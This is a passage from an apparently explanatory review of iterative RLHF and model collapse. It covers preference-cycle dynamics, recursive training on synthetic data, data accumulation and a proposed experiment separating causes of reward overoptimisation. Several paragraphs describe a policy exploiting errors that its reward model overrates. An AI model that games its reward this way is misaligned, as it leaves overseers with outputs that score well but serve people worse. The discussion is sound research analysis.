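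Consistent preferences lead to a different problem. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the original policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the policy settles at giving A about 52% of the time. With α = 0.9 it settles at 73%, and with α = 0.99 at more than 99.9%. If the reference always follows the policy, B eventually disappears. The judgments are accurate throughout, and the policy gives the answer that most people prefer, but the loop loses variety, including the answers that 40% of people would have chosen.

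Making the policy account for its influence on the comparisons would be a poor remedy here, because it would remove the training signal. When every comparison is between two of the policy's own answers, the policy wins exactly half of them, whatever it writes. The formula therefore implies that a policy optimized with this influence included would gain nothing by improving and would stay at its reference. The policy can learn because training treats the comparison answers as fixed.

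Chen and colleagues tested the dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They found 118 sets of four answers in which the preferences formed cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order, and ran their formula on each set for 3,000 rounds. Raising α or βλ made the cycles stronger and the consistent cases more extreme. They did not train a language model in these tests. They picked a rating criterion, such as helpfulness, at random for each pair of answers, which can itself create cycles.

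The analysis fits what happened to real policies. Wolf and colleagues' failed version continued from its own latest policy and lost variety. Ackermann and colleagues also moved their reference forward each stage, but quality improved and variety fell only slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 answers. One likely reason is that their penalty coefficient was much larger, at 0.05 or more compared with 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, although different reward scales make this comparison rough.

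### Models trained on their own output

Related research studies training without an evaluator, in which each generation of a model learns to imitate text or images that the previous generation produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that later generations lose rare content first and eventually bear little resemblance to the original. The paper calls this *model collapse*.

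Repeated retraining can make language models lose rare subjects by chance alone. If one sentence in a thousand concerns a subject, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on that sample never learns the subject, so later models trained on its output cannot recover it. The models' limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on its predecessors' output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept 10% of it, the model got only slightly worse.

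Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new data on the internet usually add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories. Error rose over the generations when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated alongside the real ones. The larger amount of data explained only part of this difference, because purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly.

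A model that estimates a single average shows why. Each generation adds random error to the estimate. If the data accumulate, then in generation n the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so its error has little effect on the estimate. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | New data replace old | Synthetic only, same amount as accumulated data | Real and synthetic data accumulate |
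|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for linear regression that holds on average over many runs, and *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens it to hold with probability one.

Accumulating data doesn't fully prevent deterioration. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test with generated faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found slow deterioration when data accumulated but each generation could train on only a fixed amount of it. Researchers also disagree about how much real data is necessary. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that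 errors grow exponentially without enough real data. *Position* (2025), a paper on competing uses of the term "model collapse", argues that error probably stays bounded under accumulation even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises more recent theory, which finds that accumulation works only under further conditions.

#### How far the parallel holds

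Gauthier and colleagues compare alignment collapse to model collapse, but they describe the first as exploitation of a reward and the second as passive drift. Mixing in older data dilutes the errors of a model trained on its own output, because those errors have no particular direction. It doesn't stop RLHF from optimizing a policy toward whatever its reward model overrates.

New data is also more useful in iterative RLHF, where a judge adds information about the latest outputs, than in model collapse, where each new batch contains only what the previous model learned, plus its mistakes. This may be why replacing old data ruins models trained on their predecessors' outputs, while Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved even when trained on only the latest round. Keeping old data helps in both settings, but in RLHF it gives the reward model a wider range of outputs to compare.

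The parallel is closer when the judge is a copy of the policy, because its labels then add little outside information. It is also closer when people choose which outputs enter the next training set. Ferbach and colleagues showed that these choices act as a reward, so retraining a model on its own outputs optimises it for what people prefer.

### Separating the possible causes

A policy's true score can fall for at least three reasons. The reward model may be too limited to score even familiar outputs correctly, so strong optimisation produces outputs that the reward model overrates. The policy may have moved away from the outputs on which the reward model was accurate. Or the policy's training may not account for the policy's effect on the next refit of the reward model.

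The independent experiments can distinguish some of these explanations. Wolf and colleagues show that fresh comparisons help, which points to shifting data as a cause, but that some overoptimisation remains. Ackermann and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on the penalty. Every version in both studies left out the steering term, so neither study can show what including it would change. Gauthier and colleagues included it, but their larger gain came from a method with access to the true preferences, and they trained each language model only once.

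A better test would compare five kinds of run with the same starting policy, penalty, reward-model size and total number of labels:

- In a *frozen* run, all the labels go to the starting policy's outputs, and the reward model never changes.
- In an *ordinary* run, the developer refits the reward model each round to the current policy's outputs and uses fixed-evaluator updates.
- In a *swapped* run, the refits use outputs from a different ordinary run. The data shift in much the same way, but the policy has no influence on its own evaluator.
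- In a *foresighted* run, the updates include an estimate of the steering term that needs no additional labels.
- In a *shuffled* run, the updates use corrections of the same sizes, assigned at random to the candidate answers.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs beat frozen ones | The frozen reward model failed because the policy's outputs had shifted |
| True scores fall in ordinary runs even with very frequent refits | The reward model is too limited or has too few labels |
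| Swapped runs beat ordinary ones | A policy's own outputs reinforce the errors it exploits |
| Foresighted runs beat both ordinary and shuffled ones | Leaving out the steering term was costing quality |

The shuffled runs are needed because any correction that disturbs the policy's pursuit of the highest score could reduce overoptimisation, even if it doesn't predict the next refit. The experiment would also need several reward-model sizes, since the steering term should matter less as the reward model improves. The final judge should have played no part in the labelling. Ten or more rounds would show whether the early gains last. With several seeds for each kind of run, the experiment would take a lot of computing time for a large model, but Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took only about 35 hours per run on a single graphics processor.
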